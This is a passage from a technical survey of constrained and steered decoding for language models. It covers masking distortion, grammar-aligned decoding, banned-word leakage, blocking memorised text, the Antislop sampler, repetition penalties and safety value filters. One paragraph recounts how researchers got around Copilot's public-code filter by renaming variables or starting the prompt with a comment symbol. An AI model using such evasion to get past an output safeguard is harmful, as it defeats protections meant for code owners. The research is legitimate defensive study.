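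Even under these absolute bans, 7% and 9% of the listed words appeared in the output, possibly because the count ignored capitalisation while the bans applied to exact tokens. A model can also write the same word with different tokens. In another of their examples, an opening quotation mark changed how the model split a Czech word into tokens, so the word no longer matched the listed sequence.

Comparing characters instead of tokens catches a listed word however it is split into tokens, but can block harmless words that contain it. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. Checking for word boundaries helps, but whether "cat" is a complete word depends on what follows, so the decoder has to generate it first and backtrack if it is.

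### How a mask distorts the allowed outputs

A hard constraint can distort the model's output distribution even when its list of forbidden tokens is perfectly accurate. Suppose the first token is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, and the base model goes on to write a forbidden token 99% of the time after a but never after b.

| | Base model | Masking | Conditioning on an allowed ending |
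|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a forbidden token | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| a, then an allowed token | 0.009 | 0.900 | 0.083 |
| b | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.917 |

Masking changes nothing at the first step because both tokens can still lead to an allowed output, so 90% of outputs start with a. After a, masking removes the forbidden token, and all of its probability passes to the rare alternative. If the base model wrote complete outputs and a program discarded the forbidden ones, only 0.009 / 0.109 of the remainder, or about 8%, would start with a. Masking therefore produces the rare alternative about 11 times as often as it should.

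The KL divergence from the base model shows how much of this change is unnecessary. Conditioning has a divergence of −ln(0.109), or 2.2, the lowest possible for any method that never produces the forbidden text. Masking has a divergence of 4.1. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this divergence a projection tax. At each step, the tax is −ln of the probability that the base model assigned to the allowed tokens. It is close to zero if those tokens were already likely, but it adds up over an output if the base model repeatedly assigns high probability to forbidden tokens.

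*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the distortion with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, the model succeeded about 90% of the time. The researchers then imposed a grammar that allowed only "00000" and five-digit strings beginning with 1. This guaranteed the format, but the model's string ended in 1 only 30% of the time. In about half of the attempts, its first digit was 0, which left "00000" as the only valid string.

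In longer outputs, the decoder can also get stuck repeating itself. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes generated programs that repeat the same code indefinitely without breaking a rule. Penalising recent repetition can stop some of these loops but doesn't remove the distortion caused by the constraint.

Because of this distortion, a ban on unwanted text may act too late. If "go back where you came from" is banned, the decoder intervenes only at "from", and the mask does not make the earlier words less likely.

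### Grammar-aligned decoding

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the value function described earlier, which here is the chance that the base model would finish with an allowed output. Masking replaces this chance with 1 whenever a valid ending is possible, however unlikely. In the example above, masking uses 1 for both a and b, but the correct factors are 0.01 for a and 1 for b.

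Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from the corrected distribution grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, learns the factors from its own attempts:

1. It starts with a factor of 1 for every prefix that can still lead to a valid output, and generates one output as ordinary masking would.
2. It works backwards through that output. The new factor for each prefix is the average of the factors after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, with forbidden tokens counting as 0.
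3. It uses the updated factors to generate the next output, and repeats the process.

If the first attempt starts with a, its factor falls from 1 to 0.01, and the next attempt has only an 8% chance of starting that way. Park and colleagues prove that the factors never fall below their true values and eventually converge to them. Convergence can take a long time, because each attempt corrects only the prefixes it visited.

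ASAp was tested with Mistral-7B on 15 string-manipulation problems, 15 problems about fixed-length binary numbers and 6 sentence-parsing problems. ASAp and ordinary masking each generated 2,000 outputs per problem. The average probability of each method's outputs under the base model was then compared with its correct value. ASAp reduced the total squared error from masking's 2.26 to 1.24 on string problems and from 1.85 to 0.80 on binary problems. On parsing, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.16, but six problems are too few to conclude much.

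The effect on correctness was mixed. ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on the binary problems, but 73% less often on the string problems that both methods could solve. On one binary problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 outputs were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another problem, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct outputs and masking produced 363. Removing the distortion restores the base model's probabilities, which helps only if they favour correct programs, and masking can also favour correct programs by chance.

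The computation required is a greater obstacle. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) cites evidence that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging, and it proposes repeatedly revising complete outputs instead. *TreeCoder* (2025) lists another method, which develops many partial outputs in parallel and periodically replaces the least promising ones. This method suits graphics processors but uses more memory.

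### Cheaper ways to reduce the distortion

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, accept some distortion in exchange for speed. When their method, AprAD, reaches an error, it subtracts the probability of that exact string from the model's distribution. It then goes through the text from the start and keeps each token with a probability that depends on how far the subtraction lowered its chances. Where it rejects a token, it picks a replacement and continues from there. It usually keeps most of the text. In the example with a and b, about 9% of AprAD's outputs would start with a, close to the correct 8%.

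In their main test, Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to write without a particular vowel. The 25 prompts combined five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, with five vowels. Four AI researchers each rated 25 outputs for general quality and for whether the text respected the intent of the ban, without knowing which method had produced each text. The test used a version of ASAp that restarts from the beginning after each error, and any method that reached 2,000 calls to the model was stopped.

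| | Quality (1–5) | Respects the intent (1–3) | Model calls per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

Without a constraint, every output contained the forbidden letter. Masking removed the letter, but the outputs often dropped letters from words or used Cyrillic lookalikes. One set of instructions written without the letter "i" had "unches" in place of "inches". ASAp usually reached its call limit after a few words. AprAD mostly found real words without the letter. Each text was rated only once, so small differences between the methods mean little.

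Distortion matters less when the base model seldom breaks the rule. In another test, Melcer and colleagues stopped Starcoder2-15B, a code-writing model, from using nonexistent function names. About 80% of the programming tasks gave identical results under every method, so success rates over the whole benchmark ranged only from 30.6% to 31.6%. On the remaining tasks, 21.4% of programs worked without a constraint, 22.1% with masking, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. AprAD needed 8% more model calls than unconstrained generation, and ASAp needed 56% more.

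Özgü and colleagues learn the correction in advance by training a small classifier for each grammar. The classifier learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs to predict whether an unfinished output will end up valid. Its training follows FUDGE, but it uses only the state of the parser and lexer and the candidate token. The decoder applies the mask first and then adds the logarithm of the classifier's estimate to each allowed token's logit. This method, SHIM, keeps the grammar's guarantee in full because it never restores a masked token.

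On grammars for binary-number problems and database queries, SHIM's KL divergence from the correct distribution was on average a fifth to a quarter of masking's and about a tenth of ASAp's. So ASAp was further from the correct distribution than plain masking in this test, even though it is proven to converge eventually. It was also up to 20 times slower than masking, while SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long. Özgü and colleagues did not test banned phrases, where a parser's state would probably be much less useful for predicting what comes next. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes the model's weights, using reinforcement learning on outputs generated under a mask.

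### Banned words return in other forms

A mask moves probability from a forbidden string to other continuations of the same prefix, which often mean much the same thing. In Czech, for example, most words change their endings with case, number or tense, so a ban on one form leaves the others available.

Jon and colleagues counted how often this happened on a standard set of news articles. They compared a first translation with a human reference, listed every word that appeared only in the machine's version, and banned those words from a second translation. The exact forms still appeared in 9% of cases. When the researchers reduced all words to their dictionary forms, the figure rose to 34%, so another quarter of the listed words had appeared with a different ending or spelling, such as "diskuzi" for "diskusi" (discussion).

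The system behind these figures received the list along with the English sentence, after training on examples in which the listed words were absent from the correct translation. Its decoder did not ban those words, so it could still output a listed word. A decoder that blocked the exact forms would bring the 9% close to zero, but it would leave the other forms available and might make them more common.

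Jon and colleagues tried to close this gap by training the system with word stems instead of full forms. The gap shrank from 25 to 17 percentage points, but mainly because the share of banned words that returned in their exact form rose from 9% to 22%. Counting by dictionary form, the share rose from 34% to 39%. Translation quality fell from 38.5 to 36.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers could instead list every inflected form, but the longer list would be more likely to match harmless text.

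### Blocking exact copies leaves close ones

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested an absolute ban in the decoder on a much larger scale. Their method, MemFree, prevents a model from repeating passages of its training data. Before choosing a token, the decoder checks whether that token and the nine before it form a listed sequence, and if so, sets the token's probability to zero.

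The list contained every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues stored it in a Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses a listed item but wrongly flags some unlisted ones, in this case about 1%. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes and could check 10,000 sequences in about 50 milliseconds.

When prompted with passages from the Pile, its training data, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo reproduced the continuations of more than 12,000 word for word without the ban. With the ban, it reproduced four, which didn't break the guarantee because they were too rare in the Pile to be on the list.

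Many outputs were still recognisable copies. The model could break a match by changing one token, for example by misspelling a word, altering the spacing or punctuation, or writing "&" instead of "and", and then copy several more tokens. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1 and treated anything above 0.75 as a copy. The ban made outputs considerably less similar to the originals, but average similarity was still about 0.6. In 0.16% of cases, the ban raised similarity by more than 0.1, because an altered token happened to lead the model back to the original text.

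A commercial filter had the same weakness. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot could hide suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When Ippolito and colleagues asked it for a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, the filter blocked the output. When they gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote the function with those names, and the filter didn't block it. Starting the prompt with a comment symbol also got past the filter. Users might make either change without trying to evade the filter.

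The ban also blocks legitimate text. Ippolito and colleagues measured the share of correct answers in common tests that contained at least one blocked sequence. It was 1% for a set of short factual questions, 89% for summaries of US legislation, which have to repeat the official names of laws, and almost 100% for a Russian test. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English, so a Russian word takes up more tokens and a ten-token sequence may be only a few ordinary words. The effect on a real user would be smaller than these figures, since an answer can be correct without matching the reference answer exactly.

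Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving acceptable sources such as legal documents off the list, or lengthening the sequences. Both would reduce these side effects, but longer sequences would also let more copying through. To catch close copies, they propose borrowing methods from plagiarism detection and measuring similarity of meaning. They warn that a similarity threshold would wrongly flag some original text and that users would keep finding new variations. A measure of meaning would also be learned, so it would make errors that a list avoids.

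### The swearword filter in RealToxicityPrompts

The blocklist that Gehman and colleagues applied to GPT-2 in 2020 had only a small effect on both toxic and non-toxic prompts. Without a prompt, it lowered the toxicity probability from 0.33 to 0.27. On 327 prompts, every model they tested, with or without steering, produced at least one continuation that had a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts were harmless but ended in phrases such as "full of", which a model can complete as an insult without using a blocked word.

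Even these modest gains may be overstated. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords, so removing them could lower a text's toxicity score without making it less hostile. The result is for a small, early model, but the limitation comes from the word list, and a more capable model has more ways to express the same insult.

### Where a hard constraint is the right tool

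Hard constraints work best when the exact string matters. One missing bracket may cause software that reads a model's output to fail, and a paraphrase can't replace a valid database query. A grammar solves this problem completely, provided the output is not cut short. If the base model rarely writes valid queries on its own, a correction such as SHIM can reduce the distortion the constraint causes.

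The same applies to exact identifiers. A program either calls a function that exists or it doesn't, so a complete list of available names fully defines the error. A ban on a particular password or account number is similarly precise, although the decoder would also have to catch versions with added spaces or hyphens.

The easiest case is a short, fixed list of valid outputs. Suppose a moderation system must answer "allow", "review" or "block", and each answer is a single token. Masking all other tokens then gives exactly the same probabilities as conditioning on a valid answer, because no later token can affect whether the answer is valid. If an answer takes several tokens, the decoder can compute the probability of each complete answer and choose among them, which removes the distortion with little extra computation. This becomes impractical as the number of valid outputs grows, and ordinary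 prose has no complete list of them.

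## What happens when graded and absolute bans are tried on the same phrases?

The Antislop study comes close to testing graded and absolute bans on the same phrases, with the same base model and decoder. Paech and colleagues built the Antislop sampler, a decoder whose strength setting ranges from no penalty to an effectively hard ban. They tested it on up to 8,000 words and phrases that language models overuse in fiction. These phrases are tiresome rather than harmful, but suppressing them carries the same risk of damaging the rest of the text as suppressing harmful ones.

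### Listing the overused phrases

To find these phrases, Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 responses to creative writing prompts from Reddit. They then divided the frequency of each word and each two- or three-word sequence by its frequency in human writing. They left out common function words when counting sequences, so "heart hammered ribs" covers phrases such as "his heart hammered against his ribs". Google's Gemma-3-12B used that sequence 1,192 times as often as human writers did, and the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often. The settings for a 2,000-entry list specify 1,000 single words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences.

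A program compiles these lists from data, but the decoder uses them like handwritten ones. It checks only whether a listed phrase has appeared, and the penalty is the same whether models overuse the phrase by a factor of 10 or 10,000. The study is therefore weak evidence about learned judgements of meaning, such as whether a sentence is hostile in context.

### Going back to the start of the phrase

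The sampler waits until a whole phrase has appeared before it intervenes:

1. The base model writes normally, and the sampler stores the token probabilities from each step.
2. When the text contains a complete listed phrase, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token and lowers the probability of that token.
3. It applies min-p, a filter that drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, and draws again from what remains.
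4. If the draw gives a different token, the model continues from there. If it gives the same token, the sampler ignores the phrase at this position from then on, which prevents an endless loop.

The formula for the reduction is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the ban strength, from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to subtracting about 23s from the token's logit. At s = 0, nothing changes. At s = 1, the probability falls to a ten-billionth of its original value, which is technically a finite penalty but works as a hard ban. Paech and colleagues call anything in between a soft ban.

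The sampler waits for the whole phrase, which avoids the collisions that make token bans so damaging. It can check that a match is a complete word, so a ban on "cat" doesn't block "cation". It can also ban patterns whose wording varies. In one test, it removed every instance of "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open model that overuses the construction.

Returning to the first token also helps with bans that act too late. With "go back where you came from" on the list, the sampler would return to "go" instead of blocking only "from", so the model could continue the sentence differently. If the listed phrase is "voice barely above a whisper", the penalty applies to "voice", so it still discourages harmless phrases that start with "voice" at that position. Unlike a token ban, it doesn't affect the word elsewhere in the text. The main drawback is speed, since the model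 has to rewrite everything after the point the sampler returns to.

### When a listed word survives

Paech and colleagues illustrate the soft ban with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", and the sampler goes back. At that position, "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", had 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the reduction is a factor of 100:

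0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099

Min-p is set to 0.1 in this example, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to be sampled. "Mural" has only about a twentieth (0.0005 / 0.0099 ≈ 0.05), so the filter removes it. "Tapestry" is the only candidate left, and the essay keeps its subject.

Extending the calculation to other strengths shows how quickly this changes. If "Tapestry" and "Mural" are the only two candidates, the results are:

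| Ban strength s | Reduced probability of "Tapestry" | Tokens that pass the filter | Chance of choosing "Tapestry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | "Tapestry" | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | Both | 66% |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | Both | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.0000099 | "Mural" | 0% |

The soft ban is therefore graded only between two limits. With s at 0.2 and min-p at 0.1, a listed token always survives if it was originally more than 1,000 times as likely as the best alternative, and the filter removes it if it was less than 10 times as likely. Most words in a story have several plausible alternatives, so a soft ban will often act as a hard one.

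### The comparison with token banning

For the main test, Paech and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B and lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. They generated 1,000 outputs per condition from Reddit prompts that they had not used to compile the lists. For the token bans, they set a logit bias of −100. They also tested two ways of training the suppression into the model's weights.

GPT-5 rated each story from 0 to 20 on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality. On a 100-point scale, Gemma-3-12B scored 67.8 without suppression. With token bans for 8,000 patterns, the score fell to 28, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The sampler removed all of the listed patterns and scored slightly higher than the unmodified model. A smaller test with 96 prompts from another collection gave similar results, with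 wider margins of error.

Thoughtworks' *Anti-slopping*, an article from the employer of one of the researchers, confirms that the ratings came from GPT-5 instead of human graders. A model may favor certain kinds of prose, so the small gain in quality means little. Such a bias is much less likely to explain the fall to 28, because misspelled and incoherent text is bad by almost any standard. GPT-5 also rated one story at a time, so its scores couldn't reflect the repetition of phrases across hundreds of stories. The scores are therefore better evidence of damage from a ban than of the benefit of removing overused phrases. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the assessment.

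The sampler probably acted as a hard ban in the main comparison, so the result is weak evidence that graded penalties work better, even though the sampler has a soft setting and token banning does not. Paech and colleagues do not state which strength they used, but the sampler removed every listed pattern, which they associate with s = 1. A setting of 0.4 removed only about 90% in ordinary writing. Even if the strength was slightly below 1, the penalty was effectively absolute because it let no listed pattern through.

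The main comparison was therefore almost certainly between two hard bans. The 40-point difference in quality at 8,000 patterns shows the value of matching whole phrases and backtracking to where they began, but it doesn't show any advantage of a graded penalty. The study also doesn't separate the effect of matching from that of backtracking. Testing a third method that matches whole phrases but blocks only their last token, as a trie does, would show how much of the gain comes from backtracking.

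It also matters that the test used fiction, where a character called Elara can have almost any other name and a writer has many ways to describe a quiet voice. A hard ban could do much more damage in a legal document that needs a particular term or a program that needs a particular function name, because there may be no acceptable alternative.

### Phrases that the user asked for

Another test in the study provides better evidence about graded penalties. Paech and colleagues asked for a 500-word story that used a listed phrase exactly three times. Ideally, in their view, a method would suppress listed phrases completely in ordinary stories and not at all in these.

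With the strength s set to 0.4, the sampler came close to this ideal. It removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories and fully allowed those that the prompt requested. At s = 1, it blocked the phrases in both cases. Only the strength changed, so this is a fairly direct comparison of a graded and an absolute ban. The test measured how many phrases got through, so it doesn't show whether the softer setting also produces better stories.

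In the "tapestry" example, a strength of 0.4 would usually have replaced the word, so the requested phrases must have had an even bigger lead over their alternatives or had several chances to appear. An instruction to use an exact phrase three times could have both effects. The model may give the phrase's first token a probability close to 1, and if the sampler blocks the phrase once, it can still appear in a later sentence. A user who needs a word but doesn't quote it in the prompt may be less likely to get it.

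A hard ban could also exempt any phrase that appears in the prompt. This would handle the story test without a graded penalty, but it would still block a listed word that the subject calls for if the user never wrote it. The soft ban can allow such words because it relies on the base model's probabilities, which depend on the whole prefix.

This feature is a weakness when the aim is to prevent harm. The soft ban treats a very high probability as a sign that a phrase is necessary, but a user can make a threat or a slur more probable by demanding it, just as asking for an essay on tapestries makes the word "tapestry" more probable. Paech and colleagues call prompts that request listed phrases "adversarial", yet they want the sampler to allow the phrases in those cases. A developer would usually want the opposite for dangerous content. Paech and colleagues didn't test the sampler on toxic text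 and list this as future work.

### Graded and absolute bans on repetition

Research on repetition also compares graded and absolute bans on whole sequences. No-repeat n-gram blocking, a common remedy for models that get stuck in loops, bans any sequence of a set number of tokens that has already appeared in the text. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested the graded alternative, DRY, on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three of these researchers also worked on Antislop.

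DRY looks for an earlier passage that matches the end of the current text. If the next token would continue the match, DRY subtracts a penalty from its logit:

penalty = λ × β^(n − L)

Here n is the length of the match in tokens, L is the length that DRY allows without a penalty, and λ and β control the strength. With λ at 1, β at 2 and L at 2, the penalty is 2 for a match of three tokens and 16 for a match of six. DRY therefore has little effect on short coincidental matches but soon comes close to banning a developing loop. Certain tokens, such as line breaks and quotation marks, interrupt the matching so that DRY does not penalise normal formatting.

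Weidmann and colleagues measured how often a new token extended a repeated sequence. They also used MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, where higher is better:

| | Tokens extending a repeat of 4 or more | Tokens extending a repeat of 8 or more | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 6.9% | 0.077 |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 4.7% | 0.089 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% | 0.095 |
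| No-repeat n-gram blocking | 4.3% | 0% | 0.068 |

The absolute ban allowed less repetition, but its output resembled human writing less than the unmodified model's did. The MAUVE scores are all low because the human texts came from Wikipedia and many of the prompts asked for stories or dialogue, so only their ranking is informative.

The harm from the absolute ban was clearer with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Blocking repeated sequences lowered its accuracy on general knowledge questions and school mathematics by at least 10 percentage points each, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10, by nearly a full point. With DRY, results stayed within the normal variation between runs. Correct answers often have to repeat names, numbers or parts of the question, and the ban blocks this repetition even when the model gives it a high probability. DRY also suppressed legitimate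 repetition, cutting it by about half on prompts that called for refrains or repeated labels.

Weidmann and colleagues also tested a placebo to check whether any equally frequent disturbance would break up loops. It altered the logits as often as DRY did but ignored repeated passages. Repetition barely changed, at 12.1% compared with 12.4%, so DRY's effect depends on matching repeated passages. The placebo test doesn't establish how much the graded penalty contributes. DRY also differs from n-gram blocking in its exceptions for formatting, and switching these off increased wrongful penalties on formatting tokens more than 23-fold. A fairer test would give the absolute ban the same exceptions and minimum length.

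*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) comes closer to such a test by adding either a graded penalty or a hard block to DRY, each based on a count. With a Qwen3 model, DRY alone left 44 loops and scored 31.1% on JSON, a structured data format. Adding a penalty that grew linearly with the count left 23 loops and raised the JSON score to 37.8%. Adding the hard block left no loops but lowered the score to 20.0%. With a Llama model, the hard block eliminated all 33 remaining loops and lowered the JSON score from 26.7% to 20.0%. These results fit the idea that absolute bans prevent more repetition but also do more damage to the output. However, the JSON percentages are all consistent with a test of only 45 outputs. If the test was that small, the hard block lost five correct outputs for Qwen3 and three for Llama, which could easily be due to chance.

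## Is a cut-off on a learned score better than a graded penalty?

A fair comparison of graded penalties and cut-offs must use the same learned score for both. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) tests a cut-off against three graded or random rules that use the same estimates. Its method estimates V, the chance of a safe ending, for each candidate token and excludes every token whose V is below a cut-off, c.

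### How the filter differs from a tilt

The filter keeps the tokens that pass in their original proportions. If Z is the total probability that the base model gives to those tokens, then

P_new = P / Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Of all the distributions that exclude the tokens below c, this one has the lowest KL divergence from the base model. The tilt in the comparison multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV) instead. For the earlier prefix "People like you", the two rules give:

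| | should | often | inspire |
|---|---|---|---|
| V after adding the token | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Tilt, λ = 10 | <0.01 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Filter, c = 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Filter, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With c at 0.3, the filter changes nothing yet. If the model writes "should", the filter excludes "go", which has a value of 0.10, so the model has to write "be".

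A tilt changes the probabilities even when every candidate is fairly safe. If the three values were 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, a tilt with λ at 10 would turn probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 into 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. A filter with c at 0.5 would leave the original probabilities unchanged. Einbinder and colleagues consider this the main advantage of the filter, because any change can harm qualities that the safety score doesn't measure, such as helpfulness or style. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, also argue that steering at every token is unnecessary and can damage the text.

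In practice, the decoder draws one token from the base model and keeps it if its estimated value is at least c. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. This avoids estimating V for the whole vocabulary and has the same effect as the formula above, as long as one of the drawn tokens passes.

The estimates come from a small network that takes the base model's internal representation of the text as input. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 16 or 24 sampled responses to each of 5,000 prompts. As in FUDGE, they gave every prefix of a response the label of the complete response.

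### What the filter would do with exact values

If the values were exact, any cut-off c above zero would make every finished response safe. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so the filter would reject the last token of an unsafe one. Once the filter had accepted a first token, it would also leave at least one candidate for every later token. The value of a prefix is the average of the values of its possible extensions, so if the prefix has a value of at least c, at least one extension does too.

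Einbinder and colleagues state two weaker guarantees. The filter never lowers the average safety of responses to a prompt, and any prefix it reaches has a probability of at least c of ending safely. Their proofs require exact values, so the unsafe responses in their experiments come from errors in the estimates or from the limited number of candidates.

With exact values, the cut-off c determines how early the filter acts. A cut-off just above zero works like a grammar mask, which blocks a token only when no acceptable ending remains. In the earlier masking example, V is 0.01 after the likely first token, a, and 1 after the alternative, b. With c at 0.005, the filter allows a and gives the same result as masking, with a KL divergence of 4.1. With c at 0.05, all outputs start with b and the divergence is only 2.3, close to the minimum of 2.2. A higher cut-off can thus distort the output less,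 because it acts before the model generates a token that makes an acceptable ending unlikely.

In this example, conditioning on an acceptable ending would produce the token *a* 8% of the time, and no cut-off gives the correct proportions. A cut-off discards the differences in value among the tokens that pass, which a graded penalty uses.

### Why the filter rarely disturbs safe responses

An unnecessary intervention occurs when the base model's response would have ended safely but its value falls below c along the way. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. The proof treats the value as a kind of gambling game:

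1. The odds of an unsafe ending are (1 − V)/V. Let S be these odds divided by the odds at the prompt, so that S starts at 1. By Bayes' rule, S also equals the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses, divided by its probability among safe ones.
2. If a token is r times as likely in unsafe responses as in safe ones, writing it multiplies S by r. Among safe responses, the average of r is exactly 1, because weighting each r by the token's probability in safe responses gives its probability in unsafe responses, and those probabilities sum to 1. On average, S therefore neither rises nor falls. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.
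3. A player who starts a fair game with 1 unit and cannot go into debt has at most a 1/m chance of ever reaching m units. If the chance were higher, stopping at m would yield more than 1 unit on average, and the game would not be fair. This result is Ville's inequality.
4. For V to fall below c, S must rise above a fixed level m. The chance of this is at most 1/m.

Suppose that every prompt has a 90% chance of a safe response. The odds of an unsafe ending then start at 1 to 9. Before V can fall below 0.1, the odds must reach 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. With c at 0.1, the filter therefore disturbs at most 1/81, or 1.2%, of safe responses. With c at 0.5, the odds only have to reach 1 to 1, so the limit is 1/9, or 11%. If p is the chance of a safe response, the general formula is

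share of safe responses disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

When prompts differ, p can be the overall share of safe responses, because safer prompts contribute more of them. The limit then holds only on average. For a prompt with a 40% chance of a safe response, the formula gives 150% with c at 0.5, and a limit above 100% offers no protection. On a subject where the base model often fails, the filter could disturb most of the safe responses without exceeding the overall limit.

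### Setting the cut-off for a learned score

The proof doesn't cover learned estimates, which can change in ways that an exact probability cannot. If an estimate has an independent 1% chance of falsely falling below the cut-off c at each token, the cut-off would disturb about 87% of safe 200-token responses.

Einbinder and colleagues restore the guarantee with conformal calibration, a statistical method that chooses a cut-off by ranking examples. They generate responses to prompts held back from training, keep the safe ones and record the lowest estimated value in each. The filter would have disturbed a response only if its lowest value is below c, so they choose the highest c at which the share of safe responses disturbed is no more than a target, α.

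In one of the datasets, about 860 of 1,000 calibration responses were safe. For an α of 5%, c would be the 43rd-lowest of the 860 recorded values. A new safe response is equally likely to take any of the 861 possible ranks, so the chance that its lowest value falls below c is 43/861, just under 5%.

The guarantee holds for any estimator, even one that gives random values, but a poor estimator provides less safety because it needs a more lenient cut-off to stay within the same α. The guarantee also requires new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. It covers responses that the automated judge labels safe, so mistakes in those labels affect it.

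In the experiments, the filter altered a share of safe responses close to α at every setting. So α approximates the rate of unnecessary intervention as well as limiting it, and at α = 0.45 a developer can expect the filter to alter nearly half of all safe responses.

### How errors in the score affect each rule

Einbinder and colleagues also argue that the filter withstands errors better than the tilt. Let η be the largest error in any token's estimated value. They measure the damage by the total variation distance, the share of probability that the errors move from some tokens to others. For the tilt, this is at most

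tanh(λη/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, roughly equals its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones. With an error η of 0.1, the limit rises from 0.10 at λ = 2 to 0.46 at λ = 10. A stronger tilt is more sensitive to error because an error of η can change a token's multiplier by a factor of e^(λη).

Score errors can affect the filter only for tokens whose true value is within η of the cut-off. For "People like you", an error of 0.1 makes no difference at c = 0.65, because the true values of 0.40, 0.90 and 1.00 are all more than 0.1 from the cut-off. At c = 0.35, the same error could lower the estimate for "should" from 0.40 to 0.30. The filter would then exclude the word and move half of the total probability, which is more than the tilt's limit even at λ = 10. Neither rule is always safer, but the filter works best when candidates are either clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

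The filter also has an advantage that these formulas don't capture, because after calibration it depends only on the order of the estimates. If an estimator squeezed all its values into the range from 0.8 to 1 without changing their order, calibration would move c accordingly and the same tokens would pass, but the tilt would become much weaker unless someone also raised λ.

This matters because the estimators in the experiments ranked responses better than they predicted probabilities. A randomly chosen safe response scored higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one 94% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset and the part of the response. But the predicted probabilities differed from the observed rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so an error limit of 0.1 is optimistic.

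Another of the proofs is less convincing. It assumes errors that push each estimate towards the wrong side of the cut-off, and shows that under certain conditions the filter still picks tokens with higher true values than the tilt does. But the filter requires every token to reach c, while the tilt in this proof only has to reach c on average, so the filter would pick tokens with higher true values even without errors.

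The accompanying simulations confirm this. One uses 50 equally likely tokens with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With c at 0.65 and no errors, the average value would be 0.83 for the filter and 0.65 for the tilt. The filter's lead fell from 0.172 with errors of 0.05 to 0.111 with errors of 0.20, so the larger errors harmed the filter more than the tilt. The filter's lead also shrank in three of the other four simulated vocabularies.

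Both rules also lead the decoder into text that the base model would rarely write, where the estimates may be worse. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a value estimate that is accurate only on average over the base model's own text isn't enough for reliable sampling from a tilted distribution, unless the error is extremely small. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues attribute inaccurate value functions to training only on the base model's responses, which is how Einbinder and colleagues trained their estimator.

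### The main experiments

The tests used three base models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B) and prompts from three safety datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with four baselines:

- ordinary decoding without steering
- Controlled Decoding, which applies the tilt to 40 sampled tokens
- ARGS, with V in place of a reward model's score
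- CARDS, which accepts or rejects sampled tokens at random, with a higher chance of acceptance for those with higher values

All the steering methods considered up to 40 candidates for each token.

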